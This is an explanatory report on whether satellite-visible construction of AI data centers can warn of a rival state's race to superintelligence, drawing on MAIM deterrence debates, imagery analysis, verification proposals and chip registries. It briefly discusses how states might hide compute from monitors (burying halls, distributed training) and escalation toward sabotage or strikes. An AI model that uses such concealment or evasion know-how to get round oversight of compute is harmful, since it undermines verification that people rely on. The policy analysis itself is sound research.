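# Satellite-observable data center construction as a warning indicator

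## Why rivals look for a visible sign, and what a data center shows

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialized chips, which companies house by the hundred thousand in data centers. These are large buildings full of computers, with power and cooling equipment outside. The biggest can draw as much electricity as San Diego. They cost tens of billions of dollars and take a year or more to build, and anyone with satellite images can follow the work. Some international security analysts have therefore asked whether a state that fears a rival's progress in AI could treat their construction as a warning, much as armies watch a neighbor's railways and airfields for signs of mobilization.

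### Progress without a threshold

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to sabotage any bid for a monopoly on it, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals fear that if one state reached superintelligence well ahead of everyone else, it might use its lead to break their defenses and keep them from ever catching up. Many specialists doubt it would be that easy, since nuclear powers would probably still have their missiles, but a government could act on the danger without being sure of it.

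So far, a lead in AI has not opened on a particular day that a rival could watch for. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes AI's progress as steady. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), spells out the implication that there is no point the United States could reach a week before China and automatically gain supremacy. Supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, which can widen gradually.

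In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI development with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, and a state knows beforehand that it will respond to one. If the United States moves toward superintelligence gradually, they ask at what point China would act. They call this a "salami slicing problem" because each step is too small to fight over.

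*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that AI developers themselves cannot predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software vulnerabilities, and that a finished model can keep improving as people build better tools around it. A foreign government has the harder task of judging all this through espionage. Hendrycks has proposed a fairly clear line, which a rival would cross by setting thousands of AIs to do AI research with no humans involved. He thinks that stage would last months and that outsiders could detect it. MIRI replies that nobody could react any later than that, and that the speedup AI gives to AI researchers will rise smoothly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* predicts that the two sides will watch each other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

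Rivals therefore look for a substitute event that comes before the dangerous capability and that outsiders can see and date. MIRI suggests moving the line back to the making of advanced chips, or to the concentration of computing power in data centers.

### Indicators and triggers

A state could do two quite different things with such an event, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

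A *warning indicator* is an observable event that makes a feared development more or less likely to be under way. Its strength depends on how often the event would occur if the development were under way, compared with how often it would occur otherwise. In a hypothetical example, a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has begun a crash program to reach superintelligence first, and then finds the rival building a giant data center. If a crash program would produce such a site 90% of the time and ordinary commercial demand alone would produce one 60% of the time, the government should raise its estimate to about 14%. If commercial demand alone would produce one only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 50%.

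Commercial demand alone produces many large data center projects. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), companies have announced more than 350 data center campuses above 100 megawatts since early 2021, and North America accounts for 80% of the planned power in the 2025 proposals. One more large site in Texas is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual, but the same site would be stronger evidence in a country with few others.

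A *trigger* is an event that someone has decided to act on, however strong or weak it is as evidence. It becomes a red line when a state tells its rival about it in advance. The action discussed here is mostly *preventive*, meaning sabotage, attack or coercion intended to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, taken before any attack by that rival is imminent. Pre-emption, by contrast, means hitting first because the other side is about to strike. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that preventive attack is relatively more likely when a state is trying to keep its own monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to stop a rival from getting one.

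A trigger has to meet a much higher standard than an indicator. A weak indicator is still useful because an analyst can combine it with others. A weak trigger could lead a state to bomb a cloud-computing business (a *false positive*) or to miss a real threat (a *false negative*). Both sides would also have to recognize the moment a trigger was met. An analyst can therefore consistently accept data center construction as an indicator and reject it as a trigger.

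### A data center from the outside

From above, a large AI data center looks at first like a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst, describes the main halls as the largest buildings on the site, usually with flat, pale roofs. The chips are in racks inside, where satellites can't photograph them. An image taken before the roof goes on may show the floor layout, which an analyst can use to guess how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

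The equipment around the halls makes them recognizable. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, so a hall that takes in hundreds of megawatts has to shed nearly as much heat. Cooling units cover the roof or line the walls. Some are cooling towers, rectangular blocks with a few very large fans on top. Others are air-cooled chillers, boxes with a grid of smaller fans. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each chiller has 24 fans.

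The power supply is also visible. A substation, where transformers lower the grid's voltage, usually appears in American images as a gray slab with steel frames and cables on it. Diesel backup generators appear as rows of thin boxes without fans beside the halls. Some sites also have gas turbines, which are larger and have round exhaust stacks that show clearly from above. Turbines let a company start running a site before the grid can supply enough power.

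Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a public database of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* distinguishes them from factories by their combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. This combination is not always visible. Builders in China and the United Arab Emirates often put substations indoors. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of chips. A power plant may be miles away from the site it serves. Smaller data centers can occupy existing buildings and have no distinctive exterior.

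Large data centers are hard to misidentify for long. Epoch AI measured the whole Abilene campus at about 3.5 square kilometers and Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana at 11. But area is a poor guide to computing capacity. Colossus 1 in Memphis covered only 0.39 square kilometers when Epoch measured it, though it was one of the highest-capacity data centers at the time.

### Power and chips

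Analysts mostly rank sites by electrical power. *IT power* is the power available to the computing equipment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). *Facility power* adds cooling, power conversion and lighting, and is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power. Two sources may therefore list the same site at 1 GW and 1.3 GW at the same time, one using IT power and the other facility power.

Computing capacity is usually measured in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same peak speed. Newer chips count for more than one, so Epoch AI converts about 110,000 of Nvidia's later GB200 processors into roughly 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about two and a half each. The unit does not measure how the chips are being used.

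A data center's chips could be doing either of two main kinds of work. *Training* produces or improves an AI model. *Inference* runs a finished model, for customers or for research. Many chips can do both, and the same data center may do both in the same week.

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how large AI data centers have become. It belongs to SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows the site from the clearing of land in February 2025 to a first working cluster in October, less than eight months later. By June 2026 the estimate was 946 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still gave that figure on November 6. At the end of November, Epoch AI estimated 1,246 MW and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which made it the largest known AI data center on both measures. At the usual ratios, 1,246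 MW of IT power implies roughly 1,500 to 1,750 MW of facility power, compared with an average of about 800 MW for San Diego.

### Ways of looking

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites frequently take images at a resolution of 10 meters, which are available for free. A house takes up only a pixel or two in these images, but cleared land, new roads and finished roofs are visible. An image from October 14, 2024 showed a marked-out perimeter and disturbed ground at a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The next day the builder, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on a data center there.

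Commercial satellite images are much sharper. At a resolution of 50 centimeters, an analyst can identify substations, generators and cooling units, but counting the fans on a chiller takes 30 centimeters or finer. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell these images, and a recent one can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Analysts can use them to check a builder's claims. In April 2025 Khazna announced that Ajman's steel structures were complete, but the Federation's analyst found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from earlier that month. If Khazna meant the buildings' steel, it was only nearing completion around August.

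Optical satellites cannot photograph the ground through cloud. Radar satellites can image it through cloud and at night because they send out their own microwave pulses and record the echoes. The best commercial ones resolve objects less than a meter across. Radar should be good at showing that a building has appeared, but it is less clear how useful it is for identifying data center equipment, and the Federation lists it only as a subject for future research.

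Thermal infrared imagery records emitted heat, so it can help show whether a finished building is running, which is hard to tell from ordinary photographs. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, in March 2026 and began selling its services in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). In Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, a SatVu executive says that at that resolution an analyst can spot when a data center turns on its air conditioning or when a substation starts to give off heat. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. Heat is evidence that a building is using electricity, but it gives little indication of the purpose. For example, the hot building in the image SatVu used to advertise the idea was a cryptocurrency mine.

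Public filings supply much of what satellite images don't show, and they are often available earlier. Backup diesel generators pollute, so an American builder normally needs an air quality permit for them, and the application may list the number of generators, their capacity and the buildings still planned. Tax agreements, utility notices and company disclosures add more detail. SpaceX's securities filing, for example, gave the chip count and power of Colossus 2's first clusters. Companies sometimes file under unfamiliar names. According to Baxtel's *xAI*, a page in an industry directory, SpaceX applied through an affiliate called Tombstone Resources LLC for a campus in Arizona that could draw up to 6 GW, and confirmed in November 2026 that the project was its own. Plans change, however, and publication rules differ from place to place. A rival of the United States can learn a good deal about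 American sites from filings, but American analysts cannot count on similar disclosure abroad.

Anyone can use these sources. Governments also have *national technical means*, their own satellites and other sensors, which they use to watch other states without their cooperation. These presumably show more than commercial images do, so the public evidence is best treated as a minimum estimate of what governments can see.

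### Where views divide

A threat of sabotage deters only if each side can observe what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this requirement is a bigger problem than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. For data centers, the disagreement is about four questions.

- How closely can an outsider measure a site's capacity? Epoch AI reckons that its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. That will separate a 1 GW site from a 100 MW one, but not from one of 1.2 GW.
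- Does capacity reveal use? SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and the cooling units on the outside look the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers.
- Could a state hide the computing? Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) stresses how hard it is to conceal the massive chillers. Wildeford and Delaney think underground sites might escape notice, or distributed training, in which a network links chips at several separate sites to train one model.
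- Does construction give clear dates, early enough to matter? Among the sites Epoch AI first tracked, the time from the start of building to 1 GW of facility power ran from 1 to 3.6 years, and most open in stages. The record for the largest single site, meanwhile, Epoch AI finds, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which looks a lot like the smooth curve that sent people searching for a substitute in the first place.

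## The case for treating construction as a warning sign

The case for watching data centers starts with the number of chips a large training run needs. Training a model takes a certain number of calculations, which a developer can do quickly on many chips or slowly on a few. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of the most powerful systems of that time at about 10²⁵ operations. A state that wanted to finish a run a hundred times larger in 100 days would need about 350,000 H100 chips, if each sustained a third of its peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, those chips would draw about 290 MW of IT power. With a tenth as many chips, the run would last nearly three years, and by then a rival would probably have trained a better model.

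A state trying to move quickly has therefore needed a very large site, and not only for training. The fully automated AI research that Hendrycks most wants to deter would consist largely of inference, which also requires data centers.

### Large, slow and in the open

The Federation of American Scientists says sites of this size usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, though Colossus 2 took much less time. The Federation's analyst divides the work into stages that an outsider can follow: site clearing, data hall planning, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and power equipment, and commissioning.

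Construction could turn a smooth trend into dated events, because satellite images can show when a hall gets its roof. Analysts can also use these dates to check a builder's claims. In October 2024 Khazna promised to finish its Ajman data center within 15 months and to have it operating by the third quarter of 2025. Images from the following months made that schedule look unworkable, and by April 2025 the company was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase. A foreign analyst who relied on images of the foundations instead of the press releases would have made a better forecast. It is harder to determine whether such dates line up with anything dangerous.

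Satellite observation also doesn't require permission from the country being watched. Wasil and colleagues sort ten ways of detecting forbidden AI work by how much cooperation each requires, and they put satellite observation in the group that a state can use entirely on its own. The alternatives are more intrusive. To learn about a rival's algorithms, a government needs informants or hackers, and Jason Ross Arnold warns in the AI Frontiers essay on observability that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to tell apart from stealing its secrets to get there first. A satellite image of a cooling plant doesn't reveal training methods, so this is probably the least provocative form of monitoring available.

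Finally, large physical objects are hard to lie about. In 2024 xAI received permission to install 15 temporary gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis, according to the Federation's analyst, but photographs from an airplane showed 35 there by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Local campaigners used pictures to settle a factual dispute without access to the site or help from its owner.

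A rival government could try harder than a company to deceive, but if exaggerating its construction would invite sabotage, it is more likely to hide it. Wasil and colleagues mention burying the halls or pumping their heat into a large body of water. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, add that hiding creates its own risks. For example, few companies have experience with underwater data centers, so a state that wanted one might have to hire from that small group, and anyone it hired could become an informant. How well concealment would work is disputed, but it would take money and time that a competitor building openly could spend on chips.

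### MAIM and its escalation ladder

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the MAIM proposal in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Part of the proposal is a prediction that great powers would threaten to wreck each other's most dangerous AI projects, and that these threats would discourage them from starting such projects.

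MAIM's name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the saboteur therefore does not need forces that could survive a first strike. They also argue that the victim does not need to know who did the damage, since a developer who expects sabotage from somebody has reason to hold back.

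The threatened actions form an escalation ladder. The first step is espionage, to learn what the rival is doing and what to attack. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or hackers degrade its training. The third is open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or on nearby power plants. The fourth is missile strikes on the data centers themselves, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think would probably be unnecessary. The last is a wider conflict.

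Much of their advice is about keeping states from escalating by accident. They recommend that governments tell each other in advance what would provoke which response, put large data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary services such as chatbots.

### What MAIM claims about watching rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that spying on a rival's AI project and sabotaging it are both relatively easy. Their plan relies mainly on espionage at first. They hope the threat of sabotage will later give states leverage to demand transparency, including inspections in which AI systems check a data center without revealing its owner's secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax enough for well-resourced governments to access their information. Critics doubt that these methods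 would give a clear enough picture in time.

They treat data centers mainly as targets and places to inspect, and say much less about them as evidence. Arnold points out in AI Frontiers that the proposal has no list of things to observe, although it emphasizes computing power, chips and data centers and mentions the activities of AI companies' scientists. The proposal also doesn't specify the size at which a site becomes alarming, or whether breaking ground should count as evidence.

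The reply to critics leaves the same gap. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centers are so large and hot that a developer could not easily put them underground, out of reach of conventional attack. That is a claim about vulnerability. A reader can infer that a site too hot to bury is also too hot to hide, but being easy to find is different from being easy to destroy, since a bunker can be in a known location and still withstand attack.

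The red line is fully automated AI research, which satellites cannot observe. Construction can show at most that a state will soon have the capacity for it. If a rival starts work on an unusually large site, the sensible first response is on the bottom rung of the escalation ladder, where a state can point more satellites at the site, ask about it through diplomats, and find out who the customers are. A mistake at that stage wastes some analysts' time, but the same mistake near the top could start a war, so a state should need stronger evidence at each rung, and construction alone justifies only the lower ones.

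Hendrycks and Khoja also write that if automated research turned out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, better transparency could let states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. The start of construction on a huge data center could in principle be one. They also deny that a line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and other states seem unwilling to test the threshold. On this view, a government could treat large construction projects as a reason for growing concern without ever publishing a figure in megawatts. But vagueness works less well for data centers than for attacks on a power grid. A state can refrain from attacking the grid, but it has ordinary commercial reasons to build data centers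 and would need to know which ones were acceptable.

Their argument suggests that hardening a data center would be a stronger warning sign than its size. They advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that look like a drastic escalation, and say that a rival that did so while refusing to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. Burying a large data center is expensive and slow, and a cloud-computing business has little reason to do it, so by the test for warning indicators it is much stronger evidence than another above-ground data center in Texas. However, the builder might only be protecting itself from the sabotage that MAIM threatens, and this would look the same in satellite images as a bid for dominance.

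### Images as one layer among several

Other researchers want to use satellite images instead to check that states are keeping an agreement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 newsletter post, argues that with good verification tools the United States and China could both slow down automated AI development without naively trusting each other. Wasil and colleagues consider agreements that might limit the size of data centers or forbid unlicensed training above some number of operations. They want a verification system to give "early and reliable warning signs", meaning that it would very probably detect cheating, and would do so before the cheater gained a meaningful advantage.

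If an agreement required states to declare their large data centers, an undeclared one would have few innocent explanations. Suppose again that a government sees a 10% chance that its rival has begun a crash program. Suppose also that such a program would produce an undeclared site 90% of the time, and that without one, sloppy paperwork would produce an undeclared site 5% of the time. Finding an undeclared site should then raise the government's estimate to about 67%. Without the duty to declare, the government would again have to guess how much of the construction is commercial.

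Nuclear inspectors already work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has its own team of satellite imagery analysts. Wasil and colleagues report that it routinely uses images to evaluate what governments tell it and to plan inspections. Baker and colleagues report that its inspectors also visit nuclear facilities during construction to make sure that they have no hidden rooms or piping, and suggest that similar visits could look for rooms where a data center might hold undeclared chips.

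Arms control offers a second precedent. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Later nuclear treaties kept the rule against interference. Wasil and colleagues propose similar commitments for AI, along with data exchanges. An AI treaty could, for instance, forbid members to cover cooling units. But states have to want such rules, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons has expired, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

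The researchers disagree somewhat about how far to rely on the images. The Federation's analyst recommends them as one element of verification but says they are poorly suited to showing what the chips inside are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view by a different argument in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers, which makes large buildings a less reliable sign. Satellites and intelligence work can still reveal the broad outline of a state's investment in computing and power, and make undeclared sites harder to run. But they are of limited use for checking rules about the computations themselves, which other states could not verify today. Harack and colleagues think that five years of serious work on monitoring equipment and a jointly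 trusted data center could change that.

Baker and colleagues are the most skeptical. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

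Baker and colleagues do not include satellite images in their six layers of verification, each of which is supposed to be able to verify compliance on its own. They place the images among 15 supplementary methods that they consider either too narrow or too easy to get around, and the images help with only one part of the problem, finding hidden data centers. Wasil and colleagues, who call national technical means a "valuable starting point", expect each method to have weaknesses that the others cover, in what they call a Swiss cheese model. Satellites can show inspectors where to go, but neither group expects satellites to replace inspectors, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

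### Inspection or attack

One can support using satellite images under a treaty without supporting the bombing of the sites they show. Wasil and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate question and call for proportionate responses, milder for small-scale chip smuggling than for an illegal training run. Baker and colleagues worry about verification tools that could double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In a system like theirs, a suspicious image would lead to questions and then perhaps a visit, and the matter would end there if the building turned out to be a warehouse.

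Their advice on where to build reflects this difference. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centers built away from cities so that a strike would spare civilians, while Harack and colleagues want to keep them away from advanced military equipment so that a state could let foreign inspectors in without exposing its other secrets.

The proposals could still fit together. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as the route to verification, because governments will not hurry to open their data centers without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage would give them one. If they are right, the threats would come first, and rivals would initially have to interpret each other's construction without declarations to compare it with.

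## The case that buildings are a poor guide

Skeptics accept that the buildings are easy to see, but argue that a government could photograph every large data center its rival builds and still misjudge the rival's AI program, because the same building could mean very different amounts of progress. Some would rather count AI chips.

### Progress that needs no new building

Arnold's essay on observability, published in AI Frontiers in August 2025, makes the fullest case for doubt. He argues that computing power, chips and data centers are weak proxies for progress toward superintelligence, and that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies and inspectors to follow. He also argues that many organizations do the work at many sites, which leaves a lot to watch, and that spying to fill the gaps can itself lead to a confrontation.

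The weakness of the proxies matters most for data centers. Arnold says governments should also follow new algorithms, new model architectures (the basic designs of the networks) and ways of learning more from less data. A company can make any of these advances without building a data center. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. He writes that it cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, and that its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to a report he cites from The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. An analyst ranking AI companies by their chips or buildings would probably have put DeepSeek too low.

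DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence that buildings don't reveal how good a company's models are. It is weaker evidence that a company with few chips can take the lead, since R1 roughly matched models that American companies already had. Comparisons of training costs also depend on what is counted, because the cost of one training run leaves out earlier experiments and the chips a company already owns.

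*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, MIRI, 2024) describes a "performance effect" that normally favors whoever has the most computing power. If everyone learns the same efficient methods, the developer with the most chips still gets the best model. DeepSeek published its methods, so its larger competitors could use them too. A more worrying case would be a state that made a similar discovery and kept it secret.

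Any fixed size limit also goes out of date as methods improve. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold a year. If both trends hold, the power needed to train a model of given ability in a given time falls almost fivefold a year. A run that needs 290 MW of IT power today would need about 60 MW next year and 13 MW the year after.

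How much this matters depends on what a government fears. A megawatt threshold will soon be useless for warning of a particular AI ability, such as designing a dangerous virus. But if the government fears falling behind, the largest sites remain worth watching, because a rival that wants a big lead still needs more computing power than everyone else has at the time.

### False alarms and missed threats

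In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States notices that China is stockpiling advanced chips. American officials conclude that China is surging ahead and activate their sabotage plans, but China is only preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. China retaliates, and the conflict escalates. In his example of a false negative, American spy agencies miss China's adoption of a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

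Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) anticipate the false alarm in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, but Arnold isn't optimistic that either government would distinguish destabilizing projects from consumer services accurately and in time.

A frightened government may also decide that attacking on a false alarm is less bad than being dominated by its rival. Suppose it thinks that domination would be eight times as bad as the war it would risk by attacking, and that an attack would succeed. It should then attack whenever it puts the chance of a crash program above 12.5%. In the earlier example, one giant data center in a country with heavy commercial construction raised the estimate from 10% to 14%, so even this weak evidence would be enough to raise it past that threshold. A real government could also wait for more information, but Arnold worries that each side might expect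 the other to attack and try to strike first.

His point about speed applies less to buildings than to other kinds of monitoring. He refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, too quickly for any satellite operator to respond. But the takeoff would have to run on data centers that already existed, so an analyst could have known about the capacity long beforehand without knowing when anyone would use it that way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this stage at months to years, and that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That may be a fair defense of MAIM, but it doesn't make it easier for either side to see what the other is doing.

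Decentralization is a bigger problem for spies than for satellite analysts. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies developing frontier models, plus several in Europe, and some of them work at many sites. Infiltrating them all would be much harder than watching the largest buildings. Epoch AI alone covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

Satellite images are ambiguous, so governments that want to know what a large new hall is for could also turn back to espionage. Arnold notes that the Cold War powers tacitly allowed each other some spying, and that botched missions still nearly set off dangerous escalations. He thinks spying is currently easier for China, because American AI companies have lax security, while leading Chinese firms work closely with a government that can watch its own people with few restrictions. Chinese companies do release many models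 openly, which helps outsiders, but the United States would probably still have to rely more on images than China would.

### What the roof covers

According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. It is hard to tell from the images, they argued, how many chips a data center contains, what type they are and how much power it uses.

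Each of these gaps can greatly change an estimate of computing power. Newer chips do more with the same electricity. At an improvement of 1.6 times a year, two identical halls fitted out two years apart would differ in computing power by a factor of about 2.6, though their cooling units might look the same. An analyst estimating power use can count the fans on a cooling tower but cannot tell from a photograph how fast they are turning. A half-empty hall could also look much like a full one.

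Even a well-documented site in the United States, with a known owner and regulatory filings to consult, leaves important questions open. Epoch AI follows a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, from the clearing of land in November 2021. It estimates the site's IT power at 237 MW and lists the generations of Google chips it thinks are inside. It names Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as the user, but labels this "speculative".

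The Federation's analyst answers that images still support independent checks of construction and broad estimates of capacity. These positions are compatible because Heim and Pilz were asking whether images could show where computing power is going, while the analyst was mostly asking whether a builder had done what it said it would.

However, the analyst admits that finding large data centers from scratch may not be feasible, because the buildings can be too generic to recognize without knowing where to look. Builders had announced both of her test sites, Ajman and Colossus, so they provide little evidence of how many unannounced data centers an analyst would find.

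### The missing red line

Even a government that could measure a rival's data centers perfectly would still have to decide how much construction was too much. The "salami slicing problem" that Wildeford and Delaney raise about AI progress applies here too, since a company can expand a site one hall at a time and no single hall would justify a war.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that other countries would accept such a red line as legitimate. Governments now regard AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, they argue, states would have to come to see frontier training runs or the construction of large data centers as acts of war. They point out that nuclear weapons do have a red line at the building stage, at least for countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize as nuclear powers. But that line is clear, and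 few people build nuclear weapons for commercial reasons.

Three RAND analysts raised related objections soon after the MAIM proposal appeared. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead a state to attack too early. Mazarr also argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that such intelligence is too unreliable to justify a war and that there is no obvious threshold for launching one.

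Rehman and colleagues also argue that a threat of sabotage might not deter, because a state that halted its AI program would lose about as much as one whose program a rival had wrecked. A red line at data center construction would be easier to see than one at automated research, but it would make this problem worse, because a state that respected it might also have to give up ordinary cloud computing.

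Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a line does not have to be precise. They compare deterrence to law, where a term such as "reasonable" constrains people without an exact definition. They concede that an empty threshold like "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations, and they want continuing talks to make vague lines clearer. If talks failed, they say, the rival would learn from the early steps of escalation that it had gone too far. For data centers, this means that a company might learn that its site was too large only after somebody had sabotaged it, whereas a court hears both sides before it decides what was reasonable.

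Two of the RAND critics have since worked on strategies that depend less on finding the right moment to act. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Under either approach, a government would still want to know what its rival was building, but it would not have to decide which building would justify an attack.

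### Counting chips instead

Scher and Thiergart agree that states need something physical to monitor, but they think data centers are the wrong choice and would instead track AI chips from the factory onward.

Chips are closer than buildings to what an AI agreement would regulate. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and probably only a small fraction hold AI chips. In 2024, more than 80% of data center electricity went to non-AI computing. If a treaty made states declare every site above, say, 5 MW, it would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. States would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into those sites, and inspectors who did get in would spend their time looking for AI chips anyway.

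This argument is strong for medium-sized buildings but much weaker for giant campuses. AI's share of data center power has presumably grown since 2024, and a company that builds a new gigawatt site is very likely to fill it with AI chips. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that searching for data centers may work if the only sites that matter have more than 50,000 AI chips.

Their other main reason is that fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips used for AI. Many construction firms, by contrast, can put up a large building with power and cooling. The chip factories also depend on specialized equipment such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably prevent secret chip production for years by monitoring this supply chain. They add that a state could pool many small clusters of chips for one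 training run, which would make any single building less informative.

### How a count would work

To start a count of AI chips, each country would declare which data centers house them and how many each one has. Inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of the declared chips. If a site declared 100,000 chips but had secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

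The results would go into a registry of who owns each chip and where it is, and owners would have to report sales and moves. Since a state could move chips between inspections, the sites might also need security cameras and perimeter controls. Scher and Thiergart suggest concentrating the chips in fewer data centers to make this easier. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

New chips are easier to track. Monitors at the factories could record chips as they came off the production line, follow them to their destinations, and then check the factories' output against the registry.

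Later, inspectors could use the chips to help prove where they are. A server in a known place would send a message to the chip, which would sign its reply with a secret digital key, and the server would time the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply would prove little, since the delay might be in the network. With several servers in different places, inspectors could narrow the area without entering the building or learning its exact address.

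The secret key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could put another device near the server to answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure against a determined government. In 2024 they expected a more secure chip to take at least two years to develop. They also describe a possibly faster option, which is to seal a small security processor and an existing chip in an enclosure that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. They estimated that this would take one or two years to develop and about another year to produce and fit.

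The biggest gap is the existing stock of chips. Scher and Thiergart say there are millions, and that as far as they know nobody has tracked them centrally. If a country had two million H100s and inspectors accounted for 90% of them, the other 200,000 could complete the hypothetical training run from earlier, which took 350,000 chips 100 days, in about 175 days. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden run more than a hundred times slower. If the country could use only its hidden chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the stock.

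### Who has to agree

Unlike satellite observation of buildings, all of this requires cooperation from the country being watched. Inspectors need visas, and factories have to let monitors in. Scher and Thiergart call their low-tech approach feasible today but politically difficult. Their report assumes that the major powers already want an agreement, with worldwide political will similar to that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

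A government could do part of the count alone. It could look for undeclared data centers through informants, hacking and analysis of power grids. If its own companies sell the chips, it could also use their sales records and require location checks on exports. The United States could use such records and checks on a country that buys American chips, but that country would have no similar hold over chips that stay in the United States. The sales records would also leave out smuggled chips and those from the rival's own factories.

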